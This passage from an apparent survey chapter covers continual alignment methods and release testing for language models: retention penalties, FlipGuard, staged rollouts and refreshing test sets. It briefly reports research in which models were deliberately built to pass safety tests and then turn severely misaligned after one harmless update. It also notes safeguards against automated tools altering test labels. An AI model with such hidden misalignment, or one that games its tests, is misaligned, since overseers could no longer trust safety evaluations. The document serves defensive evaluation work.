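Developers also have to test a model again after every update. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that a model's behaviour on a fixed set of prompts can't guarantee how it will behave after further training. The researchers built language models that passed standard tests of privacy, honesty and resistance to attacks, then became severely misaligned after a single harmless training step. They created this weakness deliberately and don't claim that it is common in ordinary training. But their result means that developers can't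 rely on a safety test the model passed before an update, however small the update is. They can also train a copy of the model on some harmless examples and test the copy, although this only shows how the model reacts to those examples.

### Protecting earlier behaviour

Self-distillation, TRACE and XRLHF all penalise a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. Chen and colleagues write the general objective for continual alignment as:

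$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}^{(t)} + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(\pi_\theta, \pi_{<t}) - \mu\,\mathcal{M}_{<t}$$

The first term is the loss on the current preference labels. The retention term $\mathcal{R}$ measures how far the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, has moved from its earlier versions, $\pi_{<t}$. The optional term $\mathcal{M}_{<t}$ represents the use of stored examples or other records of earlier preferences. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the strength of the last two terms. Setting $\lambda = 0$ removes the retention term, while a very large $\lambda$ prevents the model from learning the new labels.

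The retention term preserves outdated behaviour as strongly as good behaviour. TRACE deals with this by applying its version of the term only to pairs whose chosen response complies with the new rule. Chen and colleagues make a related distinction between forgetting, in which a model stops following a norm, and conflict, in which two norms can't both be satisfied. They find that most existing methods address only forgetting.

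An early attempt to apply the penalty selectively was FlipGuard, which Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FlipGuard*, designed to reduce negative flips during preference training. DPO only requires the gap between the chosen and rejected responses to grow, so it can make both less probable as long as the rejected one falls faster. FlipGuard steps in when the chosen response has become noticeably less probable than it was before training:

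$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FlipGuard}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{1}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) > \epsilon\big]\,\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The bracket is 1 when the fall in log-probability exceeds a small threshold $\epsilon$, and 0 otherwise. When it is 1, the extra term pushes the probability of the chosen response back up.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on four preference datasets with models of 6 to 7 billion weights, using Llama 3 70B as a judge. After ordinary DPO, between 24% and 53% of responses were worse than before training across the datasets. With FlipGuard, the range was 16% to 31%. On GSM8K, DPO reduced the score from 39.9% to 5.5%, while with FlipGuard it was 24.7%. However, when GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, FlipGuard reduced both the share that had become worse, from 32%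 to 28%, and the share that had improved, from 50% to 44%.

FlipGuard relies on the dataset's labels. If the chosen response is outdated, the extra term discourages the model from moving away from it, so a developer has to correct the labels first.

Later methods carry a similar risk. *LifeAlign* keeps a store of earlier pairs and mixes them into each new round of training, with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FPO}} = -\big(1-\sigma(s_w - s_l)\big)^2 \log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

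The squared factor reduces the weight of pairs the model has already learned. If the model gives the chosen response a 90% chance of winning, the factor is 0.01, and at 10% it is 0.81. An outdated pair left in the store conflicts with the model's new behaviour, so it keeps almost its full weight. The developer should therefore check the store against the label records before each round.

According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), an updated image classifier is more likely to get a previously correct answer wrong if that answer scored only slightly higher than the alternatives, because even a small change in scores can reverse their order. If the same is true of reward models, developers could first check the pairs whose two scores are close.

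### A release test

Suppose a developer tests the old and new versions of a model on the same 1,000 cases. The old version passes 900 and the new one passes 918, a gain of 1.8 percentage points. The new version passes 30 cases that the old one failed, but fails 12 that the old one passed. If the two versions were equally good, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the new version is better overall despite the 12 new failures.

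The developer should read all 12 cases on which the new version got worse. If they are spread over many topics and the faults are minor, the update may be worth releasing. If they all concern self-harm, and the test has only 60 cases on that subject, the new version got worse on a fifth of the self-harm cases.

An update can also reduce one kind of error and increase another while barely changing average accuracy. When Pal and colleagues added a list of forbidden requests to their guardrail's list of permitted ones, the share of messages it wrongly allowed fell from 4.7% to 2.0%, but the share it wrongly blocked rose from 3.6% to 8.2%. Overall accuracy fell by only one point, from 95.9% to 94.9%. A release test therefore needs a separate limit for each kind of error.

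One way to set such a limit is to cap the number of correct answers that an update may lose. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses this approach to teach a model to decline unanswerable questions. The method aims to raise the rate of correct refusals while keeping the loss of earlier correct answers within the cap.

Răduță and colleagues at the software company FlowX.AI use a stricter limit. Their system blocks a new classifier if its F1 score falls on any category the developer has marked as critical, or if its score falls on a frozen test set that it never trains on. They tried the critical-category check on news articles, with business news as the critical category. The existing classifier had an F1 score of 0.609 on business news, and two retrained classifiers scored about 0.69 and passed. The researchers then mislabeled 60% of the business articles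 in the training data. The classifier trained on that data scored 0.345, and the check blocked it.

This shows that the check can stop a very bad update, but a fall from 0.609 to 0.345 is easy to detect. Small differences are harder to judge because they can be due to chance. A new version that is exactly as good as the old one will score slightly lower about half the time, so it would pass three independent checks of this kind only about one time in eight. The developer can allow a small margin or use more test cases, but a margin also lets some small losses through.

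Language models add another source of chance because they can give different answers to the same prompt. Running the old version twice shows how many results change without an update. If six of its earlier passes become failures on the second run, about half of the 12 new failures may be due to chance.

### A staged release

Even a large test contains only prompts that somebody thought to include. Developers can limit the damage from untested prompts by releasing an update in stages, as Pal and colleagues describe for their guardrail.

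| Stage | What the developer does | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen test set | Tests clear cases with settled answers | The new version fails cases that the old one passed |
| Adversarial set | Tests attacks and difficult borderline cases | More attacks succeed, or more harmless requests fail |
| Shadow running | Runs the new version on a sample of real requests, while users see only the old version's results | Reviewers find that the new version is wrong where the two disagree |
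| Limited release | Uses the new version for a small share of requests | Errors or complaints rise |
| Full release | Uses the new version for everyone, with the old one ready | A serious fault appears, so the developer restores the old version |

Pal and colleagues also test each candidate on labelled examples from real traffic before shadow running begins, and a person has to approve every release. They keep the examples that prompted a change out of the test set used to judge that change, and they do not split near-duplicates or variants of the same attack between those examples and the test set. Otherwise, a guardrail could pass by recognising an attack that its developers had just used to rewrite the rules.

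When the two versions disagree during shadow running, the disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. Pal and colleagues have a stronger AI model judge real requests without seeing the guardrail's verdict. People then review the cases where the model and the guardrail differ, along with a sample of those where they agree, since both could be making the same mistake. Shadow running suits guardrails because each verdict can be checked on its own. It is less informative for a chatbot, because users never see the new version's answers and so can't respond to them.

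In the main results of *Persona Guardrail*, the guardrail's accuracy rose from 85.7% with a general description of each agent to 95.9% with a refined list of permitted requests. The test set had 2,180 messages to and from AI agents, but these results exclude messages with mixed intentions. Pal and colleagues report that in production the guardrail wrongly blocks under 1% of messages and wrongly allows under 2%. They didn't compare staged releases with immediate ones, so the case for staged releases rests mainly on general engineering sense.

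Sheng and Lu tested a partial rollback, in which software sends the riskiest 10% of requests to the old version. This recovered some answers the update had lost but gave up some of its improvements. Only one of their three cases showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a test of 164 programming problems, or about three problems. Restoring the old version for everyone is simpler, but if the update fixed a dangerous rule, the rollback restores that rule. The developer may then need to add a temporary rule to the prompt.

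### When the test set goes out of date

A frozen test set makes successive versions comparable, but its labels go out of date like any others. It also can't detect failures on subjects that didn't exist when it was written, a limitation Răduță and colleagues acknowledge in their own test set. They didn't test their system on data that changes over time.

The solution is to freeze each version of the test set and create a new version when a rule or fact changes. Suppose a rule change reverses the right verdict on 20 of the 1,000 cases in the release test above. The old model gives the old verdict on all 20, while the new model gives the new verdict on nine.

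| | Scored with the old labels | Scored with the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 900 | 880 |
| New model passes | 918 | 916 |
| Cases that improve | 30 | 39 |
| Cases that get worse | 12 | 3 |

Nine of the 12 apparent failures were correct applications of the new rule, so the developer needs to investigate only three of them. But the update failed on 11 of the 20 changed cases, where the new model still gives the old verdict. Under the old labels, those 11 verdicts were scored as correct.

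Each test case needs the same kind of record as a training label, including the rule behind it and the event that should trigger a review. Cases that a change doesn't affect should stay unchanged, because they show whether the update has damaged anything else. The developer can retire cases that no longer have a right answer and add new ones for subjects the old version didn't cover.

Reviewers who can edit the test may be tempted to relabel whatever the new model fails. To prevent this, they should decide which labels need to change by reading the new rule, before anyone sees the new model's results. Pal and colleagues similarly prevent the software that suggests changes to their guardrail's rules from altering test labels or approving its own suggestions.
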